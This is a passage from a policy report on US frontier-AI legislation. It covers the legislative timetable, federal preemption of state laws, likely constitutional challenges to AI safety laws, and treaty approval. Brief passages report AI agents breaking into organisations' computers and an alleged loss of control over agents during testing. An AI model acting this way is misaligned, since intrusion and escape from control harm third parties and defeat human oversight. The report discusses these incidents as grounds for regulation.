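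The July disclosure could reasonably count as a focusing event under Birkland's definition, because it was sudden and showed that worse could happen. But the immediate victims were a few organisations whose computers the models had entered. No bereaved families wrote to the president, as they did in 1937, and no injured community organised to demand a law.

The warnings were less surprising. Elon Musk told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", and in 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP. Congress had already heard such statements without legislating. The September appeals were new because rival leaders asked to slow down at the same time. Seventeen days later their companies signed the accord, which gave reluctant legislators a reason to wait and see whether voluntary measures would work.

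It is too early to call the test a failure. Only 136 days passed between OpenAI's disclosure and 4 December. A law that took as long as the 1938 drug act would arrive in early April 2027, and one that took as long as the 1962 amendments would arrive in June. Some proposals are also becoming stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two new proposals from the first week of December: the SAFE AI Act, which is a House discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Like Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, both would let the government block dangerous models, and Schiff's would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

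So far the incidents have changed what members of Congress propose more than what Congress does. The Senate talks in September failed over how strict a bill should be and how it should affect state laws, and another break-in would not settle either question. The politics also differ from those of the earlier cases. Roosevelt and Kennedy signed the drug laws, and Kennedy campaigned for the test ban, while Trump has resisted regulation.

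### The legislative clock

OpenAI's disclosure came in the nineteenth month of a two-year Congress. That left Lieu and Moran a little over five months, including a recess and an election, to pass their bill before it expired. In November, Lieu still hoped to pass it in the lame-duck session, Broadband Breakfast reported. An accident early in a Congress gives sponsors far more time.

Companies can release new models faster than legislatures pass laws. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 44 days after its disclosure and before either house had voted on a frontier bill. A developer that brought out a leading model every four months would release four between July 2026 and January 2028, when most duties in Illinois's law begin. Each could have abilities that legislators did not consider when they wrote the rules.

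Some of this delay is avoidable. The test ban took effect 16 days after the Senate vote, partly because it prohibited something easy to detect and needed no new inspectors. A law that relies on licensed auditors takes longer, because somebody has to write the standards and license the auditors first. Congress could still have simple duties, such as incident reporting, take effect almost at once and leave the audits for later.

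### Drafting before the next accident

A bill written in advance gives Congress something to pass while attention lasts, and gives critics time to find mistakes. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, has an unclear exemption for testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that it also covers only systems that companies offer to others, which leaves out the unreleased model used in OpenAI's test. Hearings would be an easy way to find such gaps.

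A hasty law can also be too strict. By 1978 the NIH had concluded that its 1976 DNA guidelines were unnecessarily restrictive. It relaxed them several times, and in 1981 it exempted work with the *E. coli* strain that about 80% of studies used. If Congress had written the guidelines into a statute, each change might have needed another act. Zimmerman's bill would have avoided this by letting the health secretary revise the rules, and its controls would have lasted only two years while a commission studied the subject. An emergency AI law could use the same design, though it would have the usual drawbacks of a sunset clause.

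Drafting a bill before an accident does not win the votes it lacks, and drafters cannot predict which accident will happen. A law written for runaway agents might do little about people who misuse a model that follows instructions. Sponsors could prepare for both, but after one kind of disaster, the part of the bill that dealt with it would probably be much easier to pass than the rest.

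## Should a federal law override state laws?

Any federal bill on frontier AI, whether written before or after an accident, has to settle what happens to the laws in California, New York and Illinois. These are the only frontier safety statutes in the country, so a federal law that overrode them without a working replacement would leave developers with fewer binding duties than before. Developers want a single national rule more than almost anything else Congress could give them. Supporters of regulation could therefore offer to accept one in exchange for concessions, but many of them don't want to.

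### From a moratorium to an executive order

The first attempt to override state laws offered almost nothing in exchange. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill, and Ted Cruz championed a version in the Senate. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz and others who had supported the moratorium voted to drop it once they had clearly lost.

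Trump kept pressing for preemption in November 2025, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December for lack of support.

On 11 December Trump instead signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so this one relies on lawsuits and money. It created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The frontier laws mostly require disclosure, so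 they were plausible candidates for the list.

States on the list would lose their "non-deployment" funds, the money left over from a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme after they have paid for building networks. Other agencies were to consider requiring states to promise not to enforce their AI laws while receiving grants. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, and the FTC to explain when federal law against deceptive practices overrides state AI laws.

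### What the order has achieved

The order's clearest result is in Colorado, whose 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination was the only state law it named. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. The litigation may have made legislators act sooner, but Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025 under pressure from business, so the order doesn't fully explain the change.

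On 1 July, nearly four months after its deadline, the FTC voted to seek comment on a proposed statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that under the proposal, federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

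The threat to withhold broadband money has not stopped any state from getting its construction plan approved. By 25 August the Commerce Department had approved the plans of all 56 states and territories, according to Clark's *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next*. Illinois came last, but officials attributed the delay to an inefficient plan rather than to its legislature's vote to audit AI companies. The department can still withhold the remaining money, which is more than $21 billion and about half the programme, because it has repeatedly delayed its guidance on those funds. California accepted $1.4 billion in November and told the department that the grant's terms did not override state laws, but officials largely dismissed this argument, according to Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026).

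None of this has displaced a frontier safety law. California's law remains in force, and after Trump signed the order, New York finished its amended act and Illinois passed its audit requirement. The order may have discouraged other states from trying, which would be much harder to detect.

### The three-year freeze

The order also asked for draft legislation, and the White House published its framework in March 2026. The framework says states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. By then Republicans had begun to offer something in return for preemption. Blackburn, who had blocked the moratorium, proposed a bill that combined preemption with protections for children, artists and conservative speech, as Lennett (2026) describes in *Trump and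 GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*.

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have created federal transparency and audit duties and, for three years, blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal duties would also have expired after three years.

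The freeze's scope was unclear. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the three frontier laws and displace a California law on disclosing training data, along with part of another on labelling AI content, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected courts to apply the freeze more broadly. His *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) cites a Supreme Court case about a California ban on selling certain pork. The Court struck down the ban because federal law stopped states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the ban in effect regulated them, although it was worded as a rule about sales. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a state law on chatbots for children if a company could comply only by training its model differently.

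Preemption loses a bill votes in both parties. On 16 June, 203 state legislators wrote to Congress demanding that the sponsors remove the preemption clause. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The Republicans signed even though their own president was asking for preemption. In Congress, Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

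### What Section 9(b) bars and saves

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause considerably when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. It would affect the main kinds of state duty roughly as follows.

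| State duty | Effect of Section 9(b) |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework or a report at release | Barred |
| Report incidents to the state | Barred |
| Hire an outside auditor | Barred |
| Register before developing or deploying a model | Probably barred, as part of the auditing area |
| Protect whistleblowers | Not mentioned, so probably allowed |
| Protect minors from AI systems | Expressly saved |
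| Follow general laws that don't target AI developers | Expressly saved |
| Follow rules on the state's own purchase and use of AI | Expressly saved |

States could also still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, provided they don't impose duties on developers about building or releasing models.

The bill doesn't define the word "new", so its effect on the three existing state statutes is unclear. If "new" means duties created after the federal law passes, the bill would override only later statutes. But Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at exactly those three. A judge could reasonably choose either reading, and one more sentence in the bill clarifying the word would avoid a lawsuit over it.

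Oddly, the clause would also stop a state from requiring a safety report but doesn't clearly stop it from banning a dangerous release. A release ban like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047 is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. Companies would argue that Congress meant to keep states out of release decisions, and the condition attached to the saving for deployers gives that argument some support. But if the sponsors want one national rule on releases, the clause doesn't contain it.

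The incident-reporting area is also broader than the other two. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so the transparency and auditing areas arguably leave states free to regulate models below the bill's compute threshold. But the third area covers safety incidents involving any "AI model". A state that required the maker of a diagnostic model to report errors that hurt patients might find its law blocked. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raises a similar concern about laws that protect patients and consumers. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards.)

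ARI's stronger objection is that the bill would override state laws at once, while its federal duties would start later and the market for licensed verifiers might take years to develop. The bill would also override state laws permanently, unlike the June draft. In a statement archived by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, also asked Congress not to override state laws until their federal replacements were ready.

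The narrowing won some support. The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft and now backs the FRONTIER Act, according to a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

### A floor instead of a ceiling

Trahan's revision of November 2026 would reverse the clause so that the federal act overrides only state laws that protect the public less than it does. According to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, the revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

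A floor of this kind gives companies very little. A developer that obeys the federal law will usually satisfy a weaker state law already, so overriding the weaker law saves it little besides duplicate paperwork. Companies worry about the stricter state laws, which would stay in force. That is probably why Obernolte has not agreed to the change.

Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents but 24 hours if danger is imminent. If a federal law set a 72-hour deadline for all incidents, California's rule would be weaker for ordinary incidents and stronger for urgent ones. A court could compare the laws clause by clause, which might leave companies following parts of each, or as a whole, which would make the result hard to predict.

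### What would happen to Illinois's audit?

Suppose Congress passes a law on 1 July 2027, six months before Illinois's first annual audits are due to begin. The table assumes that "new" in Section 9(b) covers existing state laws, and that Trahan's revision keeps the original bill's deadlines.

| Date | Ceiling (FRONTIER Act as introduced) | Floor (Trahan's revision) | Expiring freeze (June 2026 draft) |
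|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | Illinois can no longer enforce its audit duty | Illinois's duty stands | Illinois can no longer enforce its audit duty |
| 1 January 2028 | No Illinois audits | Illinois audits begin | No Illinois audits |
| 1 July 2028 | Deadline for developers to hire a federal compliance auditor | Same federal deadline; Illinois audits continue | Federal audits every six months, if licensed auditors exist |
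| 1 July 2030 | Federal audits continue; Illinois still barred | Both continue | Federal audits and the freeze expire; Illinois's duty revives |

Under the ceiling, no American law would require an audit during the first half of 2028, and the public would rely on the companies' voluntary promise to the White House. After that, little would be lost at first, because the federal compliance audit is much like Illinois's. The larger loss would come if Illinois decided, as some of the law's supporters want, that auditors should judge whether a model is safe to release. The ceiling would prevent the state from requiring this, however much the technology had changed.

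The floor would let Illinois take that step. In the meantime, one auditor could probably satisfy both laws with a single report, so the extra cost to companies would be modest.

Illinois would lose two and a half years of audits under the freeze. Its statute would remain law and become enforceable again in July 2030, unless the legislature had repealed it by then. But the federal audits would end on the same day as the freeze, and most states have no audit statute of their own to replace them.

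### Is one rule worth the price?

Companies usually complain about the cost of complying with 50 different laws. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, said the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through such a patchwork, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The complaint is currently weak for frontier safety, because the three state laws are much alike and most of their duties fall on very large companies. Trump's order mentions the burden on start-ups, but these laws barely affect them.

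The complaint will get stronger if more states legislate and their laws diverge. *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, also thinks delay makes preemption harder because each new law differs from the last. Each new law also gives another legislature something to defend.

A better argument for a federal law is that it would cover the whole country. A model released in San Francisco is available in Wyoming the same day, so California's legislature is in effect setting rules for people who cannot vote in its elections. Some of the regulatory work is also more than any state can do. Bullock expects Illinois's audits to deteriorate as auditors compete to be the least troublesome, because developers choose and pay them and Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write detailed standards.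 He also notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. The Commerce Department could write more detailed rules if its leaders wanted to.

Events in June 2026 support Bullock's case for federal law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The federal government will act on national security risks whatever the states do, and it will improvise if it has no statute to follow.

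These arguments support a federal law, but a federal law doesn't have to override state ones. The Commerce Department could license auditors while Illinois kept its own audit requirement. The reason to include preemption is mostly political, since Republicans and companies may not support a strong bill without it.

Supporters of state law can point out that parts of the June draft's transparency section came almost word for word from California's SB 53, and that Illinois tried compulsory audits before Congress did. If an experiment fails in one state, the others can avoid it, but a mistake in a national ceiling applies everywhere.

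Opponents of preemption fear most that Congress will override state laws and then never regulate properly itself. States have passed frontier AI laws, but Congress has not. Once a federal law bars states from going further, any stricter rule has to get through Congress, where a minority of senators can block it. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but still judged it harmful on balance because it could lock in the rules of 2026 while models kept improving. He would accept a law that replaced each state duty with an equivalent federal one. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to that in its subject matter, but not in its timing.

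### The California waiver

The Clean Air Act takes a middle course. It forbids states to set their own emission standards for new cars but makes an exception for California, which had standards before Congress did. California can ask the Environmental Protection Agency for a waiver, and the agency must grant it unless it finds one of a few specified defects. Taken as a whole, California's standards must be at least as protective as the federal ones. Other states may then adopt California's standards.

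Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules, and one large state can keep experimenting. An AI version could let California, or any state with a frontier law by a certain date, go beyond the federal duties, and let the other states choose either set of rules. It would also provide a way to compare a state law with a federal one. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) cites the Clean Air Act as a model, but for a different feature, the role of state officials in helping to enforce a federal standard.

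The waiver's weakness is that it depends on the federal government. Trump's first administration withdrew California's waiver for greenhouse gases in 2019, and Biden's restored it in 2022. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions of Congress cancelling three more, and California sued. An AI waiver that the commerce secretary could refuse would give California little protection under a hostile president. Congress could avoid this by writing the exception into the statute so that it needs no federal approval.

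A simpler compromise would keep the FRONTIER Act's ceiling but delay it in each area until the matching federal duty took effect. Congress could also make the ceiling expire after a few years while the federal duties continued. The June draft ended both together, which would have given companies some reason to wait for the duties to lapse. If only the ceiling expired, companies would have to ask Congress to renew it, and legislators could ask for stronger rules in return.

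## Could the courts strike such a law down?

Courts could strike down parts of a frontier AI law, but they are unlikely to rule that American legislatures have no power over frontier developers. The laws already in force are most vulnerable to free-speech challenges under the First Amendment, while the proposed ban on superintelligence is most vulnerable because its definition is vague.

No reported suit has challenged the frontier safety laws of California, New York or Illinois, but xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has sued over two related laws.

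### The lawsuits so far

On 29 December 2025 xAI sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law while the case continues. To get one, a company normally has to show that it will probably win.

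In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request in its challenge to California's AI disclosure law. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges there seemed sceptical of xAI's case on 18 November.

xAI's other target was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department's decision to join that suit was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's executive order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The department argued that Colorado was violating the guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended racial and other disparities while exempting efforts to increase diversity.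 That argument has no obvious use against a frontier safety law, which doesn't deal with race or sex.

Two suits from November 2026 target companies instead of statutes. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) describes one, brought by four nonprofits. California's attorney general brought the other against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. General laws like these would remain in force even if a court struck down SB 53.

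| Suit | What it challenges | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI v. California | Law on training-data summaries | Injunction refused in March; appeal argued on 18 November |
| xAI and the Justice Department v. Colorado | Law on algorithmic discrimination | Colorado replaced the law in May, before any ruling |
| California v. OpenAI | OpenAI's testing and safety claims | Filed on 16 November |
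| Four nonprofits v. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI | Continued frontier development | Filed by mid-November |

### Can Congress regulate a training run?

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this power covered marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because all such growing combined could affect the national market. Applying the power to a training run is easier to justify, since the developer buys chips from other states or abroad, spends heavily on electricity, and usually sells the result nationwide.

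A challenger would cite *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun is not an economic activity. A laboratory that keeps its model in-house or gives the weights away might make a similar argument. But spending hundreds of millions of dollars to build a model is economic activity even if nobody buys it, and the Court upheld the federal marijuana ban in *Raich* even though the patients weren't selling anything.

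Under *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), Congress also cannot use the commerce power to force people into a market. A safety law applies only to companies that have chosen to build frontier models, so this limit shouldn't block it.

### Can a state regulate developers elsewhere?

Courts infer from the Commerce Clause that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

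The leading case is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), which is separate from the slaughterhouse case about preemption. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were very tightly confined. Farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat, so producers complained that California was regulating their farms. All nine justices agreed that such practical effects outside a state are not enough to invalidate a law.

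The producers also argued that the burden on commerce outweighed the local benefits. They lost that argument by five votes to four, but six justices indicated that courts can still weigh such burdens against local benefits. xAI made both arguments against Colorado, complaining that the law applied to any system that affected even one resident, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*.

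After *Ross*, a state can probably require a safety framework or an audit from any company that offers its model to the state's residents, wherever the company trained it. The burden is modest as long as the three states' rules remain similar, but it would grow if one state required a training method that another prohibited.

A state would have a much weaker case if it tried to stop a company that did no business there from training a model in Texas. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished the law before it from laws that directly regulate transactions elsewhere between people with no connection to the state. Congress may authorise state laws that would otherwise violate the dormant Commerce Clause, so it could remove most of the doubt with one sentence in a federal law setting minimum standards.

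### Are safety reports compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How strictly a court examines a disclosure law depends on what the company has to disclose.

| Level of review | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim, without undue burden |
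| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Opinions and other noncommercial speech | A compelling interest, pursued by the narrowest means |

States usually win at the first level of scrutiny and lose at the third. Bernal applied the middle level to AB 2013. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he regarded the training-data summary as commercial speech because it helps customers compare models. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that the summaries do little to help consumers.

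Two other Ninth Circuit rulings are more relevant to safety reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the owner of Twitter, now X, challenged a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The panel sided with X Corp., holding that the requirement probably compelled companies to express opinions on contested subjects and probably failed strict scrutiny.

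The more recent ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, came on 9 November 2026 and concerned two climate laws. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, because these are facts relevant to investors. But it held that the state probably cannot make companies report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of their climate-related financial risk, which called for predictive and subjective judgments. One of the three judges would have blocked all the emissions reporting, reasoning that investors' interest in such figures does not make them commercial speech.

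SB 53 contains both kinds of duty. An incident report describes something that happened, as an emissions report does. A summary of catastrophic risk is a forecast about a disputed subject, and it looks much like the climate assessments the court rejected. A company that thinks warnings of AI catastrophe are exaggerated could argue that the state is forcing it to join a debate on the other side's terms.

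California's best reply is that a framework mostly describes the developer's own tests and procedures, which are facts about a product it sells. The state could add that customers need this information, as Bernal accepted for training data, and that preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than informing investors. I expect the requirement to report incidents to survive and the requirement to publish risk forecasts to be a close call.

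The ruling in xAI's case could change those odds. If the judges adopted xAI's broad view of the First Amendment, the transparency duties in all three states' frontier laws would be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The Ninth Circuit's decision would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, but it could influence judges there.

Trade secrets raise a separate objection. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as property. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that xAI's takings claim is somewhat stronger because the law also covers models released before it passed. But OpenAI and Anthropic have posted general summaries of their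 training data without apparent difficulty, and SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets.

Even an unsuccessful challenge can delay a law. Business groups sued over the climate laws in 2024, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the risk assessments in November 2025 while it considered the appeal (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). The suspension lasted almost a year before the court ruled.

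### Are model weights speech?

Courts have long accepted that computer code can be speech, since programmers use it to communicate ideas, but they don't give every program the same protection as a newspaper. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs. The judges agreed that the software's code was speech but said Congress could regulate what the code did when someone ran it.

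Model weights are less like ordinary speech than that software, because nobody can read an argument in billions of numbers. A developer would answer that the weights produce text, and that choosing how a model responds resembles editing. xAI argued along these lines in Colorado, citing *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated some of the ways platforms select and arrange posts as expression (Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). Courts have not settled whether even a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was.

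A rule's purpose may therefore matter more than its label. A cap on training compute applies whatever opinions the model expresses, so a court would probably review it fairly leniently, if it saw a speech issue at all. A law that told developers to train their models to give politically balanced answers would be at serious risk of being struck down.

### Is a licence before release a prior restraint?

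A prior restraint is an official order that forbids publication in advance. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint.

The closest precedent for dangerous technical information is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had relied on public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and Judge Robert Warren blocked the article, reasoning that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. About six months later a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped its case, and the magazine published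 the article.

Supporters of licensing can cite Warren's order as evidence that a grave enough danger can justify stopping publication, but it is a weak precedent because no appeals court ever ruled on it. The case also suggests that once someone else has released comparable weights, a restraint does little good and becomes much harder to defend.

The objection is strongest when a developer wants to publish its model's weights, because this looks most like publishing an article. It is weaker when a company sells access to a model on its own servers. The government would compare that with selling a drug or an aircraft, which also requires advance approval. That comparison is probably the best defence of a licence.

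Procedure could decide a close case. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and carry the burden of proof, with prompt review by a judge. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come fairly close to meeting these requirements, since they have short deadlines and the secretary must produce evidence. But the company would have to start the court case itself, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. Josh Gottheimer's testing bill has a useful safeguard that would let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline.

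### How much can Congress leave to an agency?

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using an old clause in the Clean Air Act to shift power generation away from coal.

That doctrine is mostly a risk for presidents who stretch old statutes to new uses. An official who tried to build a general licensing system out of export controls would invite such a challenge. A new law that expressly allowed the commerce secretary to halt training would largely prevent one, which is a good reason to name the power in the text.

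The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing over its lawmaking power. The Supreme Court has not used it to strike down a statute since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme by six votes to three, asking whether Congress had made clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. Most of the AI bills should pass that test. The clause most open to challenge is probably the one in the AI Kill Switch Act that would let the homeland security secretary widen or narrow the law's coverage.

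*Consumers' Research* also bears on private auditors. A private company helped run the subsidy programme, and the Court accepted this because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions. By the same reasoning, the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would be safe if they advised the under secretary, who made the decisions. A rule that made a verifier's advice binding, with no appeal to an official, would be riskier.

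### Is "superintelligence" too vague for a criminal law?

The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to make clear what it forbids and to give police and prosecutors a usable standard. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing clause that covered crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess whether it was risky enough.

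The Sanders and Casar bill has a similar weakness, because its definition leaves a jury to choose which humans and tasks to use for comparison. The bill also refers to traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, which requires another prediction.

Prosecutors would reply that the bill requires at least recklessness and that some of its six precursor traits are fairly concrete. A jury can recognise breaking into a secured system, for example. Both points help prosecutors, particularly against a company whose model had already broken into one. But executives can know of a risk without knowing what the law prohibits.

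Bernal's ruling on AB 2013 suggests how to write a ban that is clear enough. xAI complained that "high-level summary" was too vague, and he replied that the statute went on to list what the summary must contain. A ban could likewise specify the tests that a system must fail, or use a compute limit. It could also let a company ask for an official ruling before it starts training.

### Would a treaty give Congress more power?

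In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds, which Congress had passed to carry out a treaty with Britain (acting for Canada). Lower courts had struck down an earlier bird protection law that did not carry out a treaty. The Court held that if a treaty is valid, Congress can pass the laws needed to carry it out, even on a matter otherwise left to the states.

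*Bond v. United States* (2014) made that power less certain. Carol Anne Bond had spread irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of a woman who was having an affair with Bond's husband. Prosecutors charged her under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Court overturned the conviction, holding that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover such a local crime. It did not overrule *Holland*, though Justice Antonin Scalia wanted to limit it.

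Congress would probably not need the extra power that an AI treaty could give it, because the commerce power already covers frontier developers. After *Bond*, the law implementing the treaty should still state plainly which domestic companies and acts it covers. A treaty would not solve the free-speech problems either, because even a treaty that courts can apply directly ranks below the Constitution (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*).

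### Which rules are most exposed?

| Rule | Legal exposure | Strongest objection | Safer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Lowest | Too much power for private auditors | An official has the final say; companies may redact secrets |
| Disclosure | Low for facts, moderate for forecasts | Compelled speech | Publish facts; send forecasts to a regulator in confidence |
| Licensing | Moderate for hosted models, high for published weights | Prior restraint | Written criteria, short deadlines, quick court review |
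| Prohibition | Highest if it depends on "superintelligence" | Vagueness | A measurable limit set in advance |

Audit requirements are slightly easier to defend than disclosure requirements because a company can open its records to an examiner without publishing its own opinions. Illinois requires a public summary of the audit, so a challenger would probably target that requirement. The order of the last two rows depends heavily on how the laws are drafted. A ban on training above a fixed amount of compute could be easier to defend than a licence that an official may refuse for any reason.

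A court can strike down one duty and leave the rest in force. In *Sanchez* the Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to consider whether the invalid emissions duty could be separated from the valid ones. Legislators can make separation more likely by writing each duty so that it works alone and adding a severability clause, in which they ask courts to preserve whatever is valid. A court could then strike down SB 53's public risk summaries, for example, and companies would still have to report incidents.

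## What does approving a treaty require?

Limits that bind both American and Chinese developers require an agreement between governments. A treaty is the hardest kind for the United States to approve, because it needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present and, if it limits companies, almost certainly a statute as well. Presidents can make other kinds of agreement with fewer votes, but the easiest ones give officials no new power over a company.

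In international law, a treaty is any binding written agreement between states, but American lawyers usually reserve the word for agreements that go through the Senate under Article II of the Constitution.

### From negotiation to ratification

The president's diplomats negotiate the text. The Supreme Court has described the power to negotiate as the president's alone, and Congress has trouble forcing a president to use it. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) mentions that an appeals court held unconstitutional a law telling the secretary of state to negotiate a convention protecting sea turtles. A law ordering Trump to negotiate over AI would meet the same objection, although Congress could recommend talks or promise a quick vote on any resulting treaty.

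Governments then sign the treaty. Signing shows that a government accepts the text and may join, but most modern treaties bind a state only after ratification. A president can sign a treaty and never send it to the Senate, as Bill Clinton did with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

If the president wants to go further, he submits the treaty to the Senate, which refers it to the Foreign Relations Committee. Unlike a bill, a treaty survives the end of a Congress and goes back to the committee to wait. The wait can be long because the president cannot force a vote. In *Treaties' End*, Hathaway (2008) counted 48 treaties pending in the Senate, the oldest since 1949. The Senate approved few treaties while Jesse Helms, a declared opponent of international law, chaired the committee.

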